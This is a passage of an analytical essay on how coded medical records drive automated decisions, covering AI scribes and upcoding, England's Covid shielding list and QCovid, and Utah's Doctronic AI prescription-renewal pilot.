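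The lead author, A Jay Holmgren, said it was unclear whether clinicians were delivering more services or coding differently. The study covered one health system, and its adopters had volunteered, so they may differ from other doctors. Insurers denied the same share of claims in both groups, which suggests that the notes met their standards, though a well-written note with a mistaken diagnosis could also meet them.

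### Sicker patients or fuller records

The American Hospital Association calls the allegations against AI tools unsubstantiated. It attributes more intense coding to older and sicker patients, simpler cases moving to outpatient clinics, and changes in coding rules. As evidence, it cites a rise of about 5 percent in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. But this index is the average payment weight of the diagnosis-related groups that hospitals bill, so it rises with heavier coding even if patients are no sicker. Ageing is too gradual and widespread to explain why a code tripled at some hospitals in three years and barely changed at others. Changes in coding rules are a much better explanation for the coding of clinic visits in Trilliant Health's study.

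Vendors argue that their tools correct years of under-documentation and that the billing system is at fault (LaPointe 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Allison Oakes, Trilliant Health's research chief, also thinks doctors probably under-coded in the past, partly because they feared prosecution (TechTarget, *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement*). Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate but that some do not affect the patient's care.

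The insurers benefit from evidence of upcoding because it supports their case for paying less, while hospitals and vendors have the opposite interest. The UCSF study's comparison between doctors is therefore more persuasive than either side's account of the national trend, although the researchers also work for a health system that uses the tools.

### Automated downcoding and denials

Insurers have responded with their own software for downcoding, which means paying a claim as if the hospital or doctor had submitted a cheaper code. *Administrative AI* (2026), from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, draws on a workshop with health systems, insurers, developers and federal officials. It describes algorithms that adjust claims for high-level visits when the code seems inconsistent with the documentation, and others that compare a doctor's billing levels with those of peers who have similar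 patients. The American Hospital Association objects that insurers often cut payments without reading the medical record, and that doctors then have to appeal to be paid in full. Several insurers have paused or withdrawn such policies after opposition, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict AI downcoding.

Across-the-board cuts also fall on doctors who never used the tools. If an insurer cuts all payments by 5 percent, a clinic whose AI tools had raised its billing by 6 percent still receives about 0.7 percent more than it did before adopting them (1.06 × 0.95 = 1.007), while a clinic without them loses 5 percent. PHTI notes that providers without the tools tend to be independent, smaller and more rural.

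Providers and insurers also use AI in prior authorisation, where an insurer must approve a treatment in advance. Providers' software drafts requests and appeals, and insurers' software sorts them and supports the decisions. Several workshop participants described "bot wars" of automated messages. In Medicare Advantage, 12 percent of denials are appealed, and 82 percent of those appeals succeed. People probably appeal the strongest cases, so the error rate among all denials is likely below 82 percent.

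Downcoding can also make records less accurate. Compared with peers, a doctor with unusually sick patients may look like one who overcodes. If the insurer stores the lowered code, its database will show those patients' visits as simpler than they were. A treatment program that reads insurance claims could then receive codes that one algorithm raised and another lowered.

### The perception gap behind the code

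In the first section, an anticoagulant program avoided the perception gap by reading only codes. AI scribes bring the gap back at an earlier stage, because a learned model may now have produced the codes from speech. Write s for the conversation and n for the note. The link from condition to record then has three parts:

P(r given x) = sum over s and n of P(s given x) × P(n given s) × P(r given n)

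A scribe determines much of P(n given s), and coding software determines much of P(r given n). The formula is a simplification because clinicians edit notes and the coding software also uses laboratory results.

No one has formally defined when a note is faithful to a conversation, just as no one has formally defined what a pedestrian looks like. Suppose a patient mentions that her mother took insulin and that a nurse once told her to watch her own sugar. A note that lists diabetes as the patient's condition is wrong. Whether it should list a raised risk of diabetes depends on what the doctor concluded, which the doctor may never have said aloud. If the draft lists diabetes and a busy clinician signs it, a coder working from the note would correctly enter E11, the code for type 2 diabetes, and no proof about a prescribing program would reveal the mistake.

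AI tools also make errors more alike. Human coders have different habits, so some of their mistakes cancel out in a large count, whereas a popular model can repeat the same mistake at every hospital that uses it. An update could change the error rate at all of them at once, and a hospital that had reviewed 3,000 charts to estimate an upper limit on its coding error rate might have to repeat the review.

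False codes can also persist after billing. Vanessa Moldovan, who works for Magical, a company that sells automation software for healthcare administration, opposes fully autonomous coding. According to Bot Mutiny, she told CNBC that diagnoses can become part of the patient's medical record, and she worries that people trust AI-generated information too much.

### Telling better records from inflated ones

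The same tools could make records more accurate. Coding software does not have to stop after 15 minutes, so it could record the hypertension and kidney disease that hurried coders in Alberta left out. Whether it does depends on what the hospital uses it for. Ericson writes that only about a quarter of American diagnosis codes can raise a hospital payment as complications or accompanying conditions. Software that searches only for those codes would leave most other omissions uncorrected.

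Software is also easier to test than people. A hospital could keep a set of charts coded by experts and run every new version of the software on them before using it for real patients. This would measure P(r given n), the step from note to code. The hospital would have to update the charts as medical practice changed.

Reviewers need the recordings to check how a conversation was turned into a note. Trilliant Health argues that AI scribes have made audits easier because they create a digital record of each visit. But GAO warns that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts, and BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee points out that verifying what people said becomes difficult once the audio is gone.

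Several kinds of evidence would help to separate fuller documentation from inflation:

| Evidence | Expected if the tools find real illness | Expected if they inflate records |
|---|---|---|
| Blood counts of women newly coded with anaemia | Mostly low enough to meet clinical criteria | Often normal or barely low |
| Comparable diagnoses that do not affect payment | Also more common | Little change |
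| Wrong codes already in the chart | Software flags them for removal | Software leaves them in place |

The audit at the outlier hospital system resembled the first of these tests, and its result suggested inflated coding there. A larger audit would have to apply the same criteria at many hospitals, including some where coding had barely changed.

The results could also fall between the two columns. If software prompts doctors to record every mild case, each new code may be accurate, but the typical patient with that code may be less ill than before, as probably happened with sepsis.

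Researchers can't show that AI caused a change without knowing which codes it proposed. Participants in PHTI's workshop suggested requiring hospitals to disclose when they use AI for coding. A health system could also introduce an AI tool in its clinics in random order, then compare clinics that have it with those still waiting. This would avoid relying on volunteers, as the UCSF study did.

None of these comparisons shows what was wrong with each patient before the visit. The team that sent trained actors to clinics in 2002 had that information, and researchers could repeat the experiment with AI scribes to trace each false code to the doctor, the scribe or the coding software. Actors cannot fake a blood count, so software that finds diagnoses in laboratory results would need a separate test.

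## England's Covid shielding list: codes used to sort a whole population

England's Shielded Patient List named people whom doctors considered "clinically extremely vulnerable" to Covid. From 22 March 2020, the government advised them to stay at home for 12 weeks and offered them food boxes and medicine deliveries. People on the list also got priority for vaccination in 2021. The list was drawn from the whole population using codes that clinicians and coders had entered for other reasons. Its errors came mostly from delay, missing detail and typing mistakes, and money seems to have had little to do with them.

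### From conditions to codes

On 18 March 2020, the UK's four chief medical officers finalised an interim list of high-risk conditions, including certain cancers and lung diseases. NHS Digital, which then ran the health service's national data systems, had to express each condition in codes. In *How we created the Shielded Patient List*, its chief technology officer, Reynolds, described three types of rule. A rule might select anyone who had ever had an organ transplant, anyone treated for cancer in the last two years, or anyone with a certain condition who was taking a certain drug. A solver could verify rules like these as easily as the naproxen rules.

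Choosing codes that matched what the doctors meant was harder. The criteria included people having "active chemotherapy". The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP 2020) noted in a training module that some specialists took this to mean treatment in the last 3 months, while NHS Digital's original searches went back 12 months.

The list had to identify severe asthma indirectly, because prescription data do not record why a patient takes a drug. A patient forum post, *Seen this published Friday about shielding*, quotes the published rule, which used regular courses of the steroid prednisolone alongside ICD-10 codes.

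Other errors began in patients' records. Pulse's *Specific groups who may have been miscoded by the clinical algorithm*, a guide for GPs, explains that stable HIV alone did not qualify anyone for the list. The rules still selected some people with HIV, probably because their records had a code for "immunosuppressed". Some people with sickle cell trait, who carry one copy of the gene and are usually healthy, had the code for sickle cell disease. Meanwhile, the British Thoracic Society pointed out that the criteria did not name several groups with serious lung disease, such as patients on long-term ventilation.

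### How the list grew

The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, traced the list's first two months in *Protecting and supporting the clinically extremely vulnerable during lockdown* (2021). The additions in this table are net of the people doctors removed.

| Date in 2020 | Found by central rules | Added by GPs | Added by hospitals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | 868,000 | 0 | 0 | 868,000 |
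| 12 April | 1,285,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,285,000 |
| 18 April | 1,361,000 | 261,000 | 220,000 | 1,843,000 |
| 7 May | 1,353,000 | 536,000 | 318,000 | 2,208,000 |
| 15 May | 1,351,000 | 552,000 | 321,000 | 2,224,000 |

NHS Digital produced the first version of the list in two days from hospital, maternity and prescription data. The hospital data were seven weeks old, and letters advising people to shield went to 30,000 who had already died. Hospital codes also lacked detail about some conditions, which put 126,000 people on the list in error. GP records were more specific, but NHS Digital had no ready access to them and needed three weeks to extract the data.

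By mid-May, GPs and hospitals had added a net 873,000 people. Measured against the list after their review, the central rules had a sensitivity of at most 61 percent (1.351 million out of 2.224 million). The true figure would be lower, because doctors also removed some people the rules had found. The National Audit Office reports that 2.66 million people were identified in total, about 450,000 more than were on the list on 7 May. Some of them had died and doctors had removed others.

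Not all of the 873,000 were people the rules should have found. Some had new diagnoses, and the chief medical officers had added conditions such as dialysis. Doctors also applied different standards. In Liverpool, the local health body added about 37,000 people, and 95 in every 1,000 residents were eventually on the list, compared with 24 in Oxford. Liverpool may have more illness, but a fourfold difference probably also reflects how willing local doctors were to add names. Checking the codes against these additions therefore relies on doctors' judgement, much as chart review relies on the reviewers'.

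### The QCovid model

The first rules mostly selected people with a single serious condition, but several moderate risks together can be just as dangerous. A team led by the University of Oxford built QCovid, a model that estimates a person's risk of catching Covid and then being hospitalised or dying from it. Its inputs include age, sex, ethnicity, body mass index (BMI), neighbourhood deprivation, and a long list of conditions and treatments.

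The Office for National Statistics tested the model on independent data. NHS England's letter to hospitals, *Information on an additional cohort of patients identified at increased risk* (2021), described its performance as "excellent" on Harrell's C, a version of the C-statistic for events that happen over time. A model can score highly on this measure even if some people's inputs are wrong.

According to its *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment*, NHS Digital ran the model on national records in February 2021. It left out people under 19 or over 100, anyone already on the list, and anyone whom a doctor had removed or rated as low or medium risk. In the Oxford research, most people who died of Covid had scores in roughly the top 2 percent of the population. England's chief medical officer therefore set two thresholds for the risk of catching and dying of Covid: an absolute risk of 0.5 percent,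 and a relative risk ten times that of someone of the same age and sex with no other risk factors. The relative threshold makes young people's results sensitive to single entries in their records, because their baseline risk is so low.

NHS England's *Shielding and protecting the most vulnerable* reports that the list had 3.8 million people by the end of February 2021, about 1.6 million more than in May 2020. QCovid probably accounts for most of the increase, although doctors also added and removed people over that period.

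For the national run, NHS Digital expanded the list of SNOMED CT codes so that it would overestimate risk rather than underestimate it, according to a notice published with the code list, NHS Digital's *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment* (2021). The researchers had developed the model without the expanded list. In the terms of the first section, they fitted QCovid under one version of P(r given x), and NHS Digital applied it under another.

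### Cautious values for missing data

Many records lacked an input that the model needed. NHS Digital filled the gaps as follows:

- Ethnicity: the group with the highest risk.
- Sex: the sex with the higher risk.
- BMI: 31, which the agency called the midpoint in the population data.
- Postcode: the average UK deprivation score.

This is a real, though partial, example of over-approximation. Write k for the fields that are recorded, m for those that are missing, and f(k, m) for the model's estimate of risk. A sound rule would flag a person whenever

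maximum over m of f(k, m) ≥ threshold

Filling every missing field with the highest-risk value would catch everyone whose full record would have put them over the threshold, as long as the recorded fields were correct. NHS Digital did this for ethnicity and sex but not for BMI or postcode. It replaced missing BMIs with 31, just inside the obese range, which overstates the risk for most people and understates it for the heaviest.

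An example with invented figures shows both errors. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 percent, the highest-risk ethnicity multiplies a person's risk by 1.6, a BMI of 31 multiplies it by 1.1, and a BMI of 47 multiplies it by 2.5. Two patients have no ethnicity or BMI on record, but both belong to the lowest-risk ethnic group.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from the recorded fields | 0.30% | 0.25% |
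| True BMI | 24 | 47 |
| True risk | 0.30% | 0.63% |
| Risk with NHS Digital's type of defaults | 0.53% | 0.44% |
| Risk with the worst value in every gap | 1.20% | 1.00% |

The defaults put patient A on the list unnecessarily and leave out patient B, who should be on it. Filling every gap with the worst value would add patient B, but it would also add many more people like patient A.

NHS Digital accepted that its defaults would flag some people wrongly, but its account of the method gives no estimate of how many. NHS Digital marked each added person's GP record to show whether it had used a default, so someone could have counted the wrong flags. Each one meant unnecessary advice to stay at home and an earlier vaccine when doses were scarce.

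The defaults also worked only for fields that were visibly empty. If a patient's kidney disease had no code, the model counted the patient as having healthy kidneys. Allowing for every diagnosis that might be missing would have flagged nearly everyone, much as the strict rule for penicillin would have withheld the drug from everyone.

### Past diabetes read as current diabetes

Gestational diabetes is high blood sugar that develops in pregnancy and often resolves after the birth. Suppose a woman of 32 had it four years ago and has recovered. Her record still contains a code from that pregnancy, which the national run treats as current diabetes. The model therefore overestimates her risk relative to other women of her age, she crosses the threshold, and she gets a letter advising her to shield. NHS Digital acknowledged that this may have happened to some women. Default values used in place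 of missing data may have raised others' scores further.

A range check would not flag the diabetes code, since the code is valid and diabetes is common. Comparing it with her pregnancy codes would suggest a possible error but not confirm one, because some women with gestational diabetes later develop type 2 diabetes. A blood test can show whether she has diabetes. NHS Digital advised that a woman flagged only because of past gestational diabetes could ask to leave the list if her BMI was between 16 and 41 and a test of her average blood sugar, taken since the birth and within the past year, showed no diabetes. She would still get her vaccine early.

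### Two wrong body mass indexes

One man was invited early for a vaccine because his record gave his height as 6.2 cm, presumably instead of 6 feet 2 inches. BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so his came out at about 28,000. That implies he weighed about 108 kg, and at 6 feet 2 inches (1.88 m) his BMI would have been about 31.

The national run replaced any BMI below 15 with 15 and any above 47 with 47, because 99.9 percent of British BMIs fall between those limits. An entry of 28,000, which any sensible range check would reject, would therefore have become a believable 47. Treating the entry as missing would have given 31, which happens to be right for this man. But for someone whose BMI really is 60, 47 is a better substitute than 31.

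A less extreme error had much worse consequences. In 2004, a clinician recorded an 11-year-old boy, Alexander Reid, as 145 cm tall and 145 kg, which gave him a BMI of 68.97. At the age of nine, his BMI had been 14.88. In March 2021, aged 28, he received the AstraZeneca vaccine after an early invitation that he did not understand and nobody could explain to him. Just over two weeks later, official advice changed to say that people under 30 should not have that vaccine as their first dose. Those who had already had a first dose were told to have the second, and he did. He died in June of a rare clotting disorder caused by the vaccine. The coroner's report (Longstaff 2024, *Alexander Reid*) concluded that without the false BMI he would not have been offered the vaccine before the advice changed, and would not have died when he did.

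It is unclear which program used the entry. An expert told the inquest that a specification for vaccination recall had picked it up. NHS England (2024) replied that its national risk assessment was unlikely to be responsible, because it ignored BMI readings more than five years old and would have used a BMI of 31 instead. Local areas could also draw up their own lists. If NHS England is right, the five-year limit was a sensible safeguard but did not protect the patient, because another program also read the record. NHS England's letter also misstates the false BMI as 69.87, swapping two digits, and no range check would catch that error.

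The software supplier TPP (2024) already limits height to 3 metres, weight to 500 kg and calculated BMI to 150. It explained that the system has to accept a BMI of 69 because some people really have one. The practice had also made the entry in an older system before moving its records to TPP's in 2019, so a check on new entries in TPP's system would have come too late.

More specific checks could have caught the error. RCGP (2024) noted that even a weight of about 65 kg would put a boy of that age in the top half percent, that his BMI had jumped implausibly in two years, and that the same number was recorded as both his height and his weight. The college supported warnings when staff enter such data, but cautioned that GPs already see so many alerts that they may ignore new ones.

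| Error | Broad range check | Check against age and earlier readings | New measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of 6.2 cm | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Weight of 145 kg at age 11 | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Past gestational diabetes read as current | Misses it | Usually misses it | Catches it |

False values can also look normal. *Clerical error, clinical risk, and the automation of primary care* (Jukaku and Lamba, 2025) describes a London practice that searched its records for patients with a BMI over 35. Several of the patients it found were of normal weight. The search had probably also missed patients whose BMI was over 35 but had been wrongly recorded as normal.

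### Correction by doctors and patients

Doctors and patients could correct errors that consistency checks would miss. A GP may know that a patient's diabetes ended with her pregnancy, and the patient knows that her recorded weight of 145 kg is wrong. The doctors' review in spring 2020 was the most valuable safeguard, judging by the number of people it added to the list.

In February 2021, NHS Digital put people on the list before doctors had reviewed them, to save time and spare GPs work, and left doctors to remove names later. This was reasonable when a delay could lead to deaths, but patients often had to notice errors themselves, and for that they needed to know why they were on the list. NHS England says that the reason was written back to GP records, but TPP thinks the person giving Reid the vaccine probably could not see why he was on the list. RCGP reports that patients, practices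 and vaccination staff had complained about the lack of an explanation.

Objections also mainly correct cases where a healthy person was sent a letter, because a vulnerable person whom the rules missed has no letter to question. For a few days in March 2020, unclear wording on the government's website let anyone register as vulnerable, and 277,000 people who were not on the list did so. NHS Digital passed their details to GPs where it could. Many of those who registered were probably not eligible, but their details gave GPs a way to find people whom the codes had missed.

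NHS England's later *COVID-19 clinical risk groups cohort 2023* documents such gaps more openly. It lists conditions that its codes could not reliably identify and assigns them to a "non-digital pathway". Developers of a treatment program could likewise state which conditions the program cannot detect and send patients with those conditions to a clinician.

### Whether shielding reduced harm

The shielding programme had cost £308 million by August 2020, but the National Audit Office could not establish whether it reduced deaths. The health department was confident that the programme had helped but could not estimate how many people would have died without it. The national lockdown began at almost the same time, and there was no group at similar risk who had not been asked to shield.

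On 9 April 2020, people on the list were dying with Covid at a rate of 13.6 per 100,000 a day, compared with 5.3 in an age-matched sample of the general population. This suggests that the list picked out people at higher risk, but it is little evidence of whether shielding worked. Covid usually takes weeks to kill, so many of those who died that day had probably caught it before their letter arrived.

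In a May 2020 survey of people on the list, 94 percent said they had completely or mostly followed the guidance, though 49 percent had left their home or garden since shielding began. Thirty-six percent reported worse mental health, and 20 percent had stopped getting some types of care, such as tests and scans. Lockdown may also have caused some of this, but people listed in error gained little from shielding to offset any harm it did.

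The QCovid threshold offers a better way to measure the effect. People just above and just below it had almost the same estimated risk, but only those above it were added to the list. Comparing later illness and deaths in the two groups would come close to a randomised trial, although it would measure the combined effect of shielding advice and earlier vaccination.

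## Utah's AI prescription renewals: an autonomous decision on a narrow record

England's risk assessment used GP records that often went back decades. An AI system that began renewing prescriptions in Utah in January 2026 has much less information: a photograph of a pill bottle, a list of drugs that pharmacies have dispensed to the patient, and the patient's answers to its questions. Its developer, Doctronic, and the state try to compensate by limiting which drugs the system may renew.

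Normally only licensed professionals may prescribe, but a state office can waive rules for companies that want to test AI. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the aim of AI renewals as preventing gaps in treatment when patients run out of a drug before they can reach a doctor.

### From a pill bottle to a renewal

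The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. It lists 192 drugs, among them blood pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants and contraceptives. The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. A request goes through five steps:

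1. The patient opens an account, and an outside company verifies their identity.
2. The patient photographs the bottle or an old label. Image recognition software reads the drug and dose and checks the name. If it cannot, the system turns the patient away.
3. The system queries Surescripts, a network that supplies pharmacies' dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a doctor.
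4. The AI interviews the patient about the drug, the reason for taking it, how well it works, side effects, other medicines, recent illnesses and tests, allergies and symptoms.
5. The system either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer a renewal back to one. The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases:

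| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

News reports describe the phases differently. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would be a much larger test.

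The system was still in phase one seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, though it is often called autonomous. In July the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026)). The agreement ran for 12 months and allowed one extension of up to 12 more, so the pilot needed that extension to continue beyond October 2026. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic as one of four Utah pilots that month. It is unclear whether doctors were still approving every renewal in December.

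### What a fill record can settle

A fill record lists the drugs a pharmacy has dispensed, with doses, quantities and dates. It is closer to a true symbolic input than a diagnosis code is, because a pharmacist handed over a particular product and nobody had to judge what was wrong with the patient. But a safe renewal depends on more than what the patient collected. As a specification, the rule might read:

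renew only if L and M and V and T and U and X and S and H

| Condition | Can the fill record settle it? |
|---|---|
| L: the drug is on the permitted list | Yes |
| M: the request matches the latest prescription | Mostly, but it misses a change that no pharmacy has dispensed yet |
| V: the patient has seen a clinician recently enough | No, it shows refills but not visits |
| T: the patient takes the drug as directed | No, though long gaps suggest missed doses |
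| U: the patient still needs the drug | No |
| X: nothing else the patient takes interacts with it | Partly, as it omits most medicines bought without a prescription |
| S: the patient has no allergy or serious side effect | No |
| H: no new illness, pregnancy or test result makes it unsafe | No, though a new drug may hint at one |

A solver could prove that the program never approves a renewal unless all eight conditions are marked true. But the fill record can't show whether most of those marks are correct.

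Suppose a doctor tells a patient to stop taking a blood pressure tablet because it makes her faint. She still has the bottle and the last refill is recent, so her request passes the photograph and Surescripts checks. Only the interview can reveal that the doctor stopped the drug, and it may not if she misunderstood the doctor's advice.

A mistaken renewal can also make the next one look safer. Doctronic does not alert the original doctor, but it sends its refill data to Surescripts (Managed Healthcare Executive (2026)). The next check would find a recent refill of a drug that the patient should no longer take. The agreement limits this problem by capping the number of renewals before the patient must see a clinician.

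### What the interview adds

The interview supplies most of the facts missing from the fill record, but it brings back the perception gap. Suppose the system asks a man who takes apixaban, an anticoagulant, whether he has had black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut. He types, "A bit dark, but I take iron." Iron tablets darken stools, so the color may be harmless, or the iron may be hiding a bleed. The language model has to turn his sentence into a true or false value for condition H, and no formal definition determines which value is correct.

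Tick boxes would remove the problem of interpretation, but patients could still give wrong answers. In an example with invented figures, 20 of 1,000 people renewing apixaban have a warning sign of bleeding. If 80 percent of them report it and the model recognises 95 percent of those reports, the system catches about 15 people and renews the drug for the other 5. Even a perfect model would miss the 4 who didn't report it. Getting patients to notice and mention symptoms would help far more here than improving the model.

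### The memorandum on health records

Critics complained that Doctronic did not draw on patients' full electronic health records. On 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) responded with a memorandum on whether to require them. It accepted that a full record could contain a great deal that a fill record lacks:

- kidney tests, which matter for metformin, and liver tests, which matter for statins
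- blood pressure readings that show a dose has become too strong
- a new diagnosis of kidney disease or bipolar disorder, or a recent pregnancy
- an allergic reaction after a single dose
- a note that a doctor has stopped or replaced the drug.

Some of these entries are more reliable than others. Alberta's hospital codes missed about six in seven patients with kidney disease, so an empty problem list would be weak evidence that a patient's kidneys are healthy. A recent kidney test would be much better evidence.

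The office still decided not to require access to the record. Its main argument was that ordinary renewals are often based on no better information, so a strict requirement would hold Doctronic to a standard that several existing services do not meet. Doctors covering for a colleague approve queues of requests with limited review, and telehealth doctors often cannot see a new patient's earlier records. Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill, usually of up to 30 days, without the prescriber's authorisation.

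The memorandum also contains the best reply to this argument. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Missing information matters most in renewals for chronic disease, which the pilot targets, because kidney function, blood pressure and mood change between visits.

The office considered three options:

| Option | What Doctronic would have to do |
|---|---|
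| A | Obtain the patient's health record, or hold a free telehealth appointment, before the AI can keep renewing drugs |
| B | Recommend one of these, and record the reason if the patient declines |
| C | Nothing new |

The office recommended option B, partly because option A would restrict access for people without a regular doctor. It cites an estimate that 22.1 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. But option A would let those people take the free appointment instead, so it would exclude only those who refused the appointment or could not attend. The office also valued the data that option B would produce on why patients decline, which would help future policy but would not protect a patient with failing kidneys who declines.

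### Changes drug by drug

The office's other reason for option B was that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a full record matters most. It described the list as free of drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes metformin and several statins, and the same memorandum names kidney and liver tests as relevant to them. The office then proposed further restrictions on drugs that had stayed on the list:

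| Drug | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat, and similar drugs | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, recent painkillers and planned procedures before every refill; require current laboratory values, a doctor's visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year |
| Prednisone and similar steroids | No autonomous renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
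| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Require a blood test of salts and kidney function within 30 days of the first refill, and a visit at day 90 |

Any "yes" to a bleeding question would send the case to a doctor. This is sensible for the man with dark stools, because the language model then doesn't have to decide whether iron explains them.

For anticoagulants and chlorthalidone, these proposals would come close to option A. A patient could decline to share a health record, but Doctronic would still need the laboratory values from another source. A program can also reliably check whether those values are present, since a missing test leaves an empty field.

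The proposals are not fully consistent. They include no bleeding questions specific to ticagrelor, although the agreement puts it in the same class as clopidogrel. The office also proposed a blood test for chlorthalidone but not for furosemide or torsemide, which are diuretics too.

It is also unclear how many of the changes took effect. Undated slides for the licensing board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, mention the removal of one drug, a clearer process for certain others and improved requirements for health records. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the state had removed several drugs. Fierce Healthcare counted 191 drugs, which fits the slides better.

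### The first five months

In May the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a doctor. According to Fierce Healthcare, the first doctor agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals. A second doctor reviewed the rest, and in 97 percent of cases at least one of the two approved. This is why some reports put doctors' agreement at 91 percent and others at 97 percent.

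For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| AI passed the case on, doctor agreed that it should | 193 |
| AI passed the case on, doctor found this overly cautious | 87 |

The 91 percent figure is the better measure of agreement, because adding a second opinion only where the first was unfavourable can't lower the total. Two doctors who each approved 80 percent of renewals at random would produce a figure of 96 percent by this method. The second doctor might also have rejected some of the renewals that the first approved, but did not review them.

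The doctors worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. They may also have deferred to the AI's recommendation, a tendency known as automation bias. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither its report nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. Phase one was due to end after 250 patients, so the sample was probably a few hundred cases at most. If the AI recommended 200 renewals, about 6 would have had approval from neither doctor, and the true rate of such cases could plausibly be from 1 to 6 percent.

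None of the reported disagreements appears to have been serious. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rated them between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", based on Doctronic's own analyses. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

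The main limit on these results is that the doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient did not mention a bleeding ulcer, the AI and both doctors could agree on a dangerous renewal. Agreement tests whether the AI draws the same conclusion as a doctor from the same interview, much as chart review tests whether a coder has read the notes correctly. When the first doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, a full health record might have supplied it.

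### The licensing board's objections

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter of 20 April. They had learned of the pilot only after it began. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who go without this review may stay on outdated treatment for years.

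The board's chair, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that patients' histories have often changed when he sees them after six months. Smith was especially concerned about blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they pointed out that a doctor was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy and that the interview covered the issues the board had raised. They invited the board to review the results and later set up a joint working group with it.

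The officials' answer was adequate for phase one but does little to address phase three, when no doctor will see most renewals in advance. The board described how renewals should work. But if covering doctors actually approve requests in queues, an AI that asks every patient about side effects may notice more than they do, though nobody has compared the two yet.

Other critics have focused on this missing evidence. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote that agreement with doctors does not by itself establish safety, and asked for independent studies of whether the system misses significant problems or wrongly refuses refills. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, objected to deploying the system first and studying it later. Before the launch, Doctronic's main evidence was about diagnosing new complaints, which is a different task from deciding whether someone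 should stay on apixaban. In the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 81 percent of the time.

### How far a shorter drug list could support a guarantee

Of the pilot's safeguards, the restricted drug list is the most promising candidate for proof. The program writes the order it sends to the pharmacy, so a simple filter can block any drug not on the list. A solver can verify the filter, and the guarantee covers the drugs patients receive as long as pharmacists fill the order as written. In this respect the order resembles the DNA sequence in the first section, which a machine builds as written.

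The filter also reduces the harm from facts that nobody recorded. Let w(m) be drug m's share of all renewals, and q(m) the chance that renewing it harms a patient because of something the program does not know. Then

risk per renewal = sum over all permitted drugs m of w(m) × q(m)

Taking a drug off the list removes its term from the sum, even if nobody knows q(m). Suppose anticoagulants make up 5 percent of renewals and harm 200 patients per 100,000 in this way, while the other drugs harm 10 per 100,000. The overall risk is 19.5 per 100,000, and removing anticoagulants lowers it to 10 without any improvement in the records.

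Decisions about which drugs to exclude rest mainly on pharmacological evidence, which generalizes across settings better than a coding error rate does. New billing software can change a hospital's coding error rate without changing the risks of a drug such as flecainide.

The strict test from the penicillin section, that an action must be safe for every condition the patient could have, might work for some of the drugs on the list. Vitamin D and the hay fever drug loratadine would come close to passing, but people can buy many such products without a prescription, so automating their renewal achieves little. Renewing apixaban fails the test, and so does refusing to renew it, because a patient who stops taking it may have a stroke. The program then has to pass the case to a doctor, who has to respond before the tablets run out.

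Most drugs on the list fall between these extremes. They need a measured upper limit on q(m), and the pilot is too small to provide one for each drug. If the 250 patients in phase one were spread evenly, there would be little more than one per drug. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a second pilot, run by Legion Health, that covers only maintenance psychiatric drugs, so the same number of patients would provide more data on each one.

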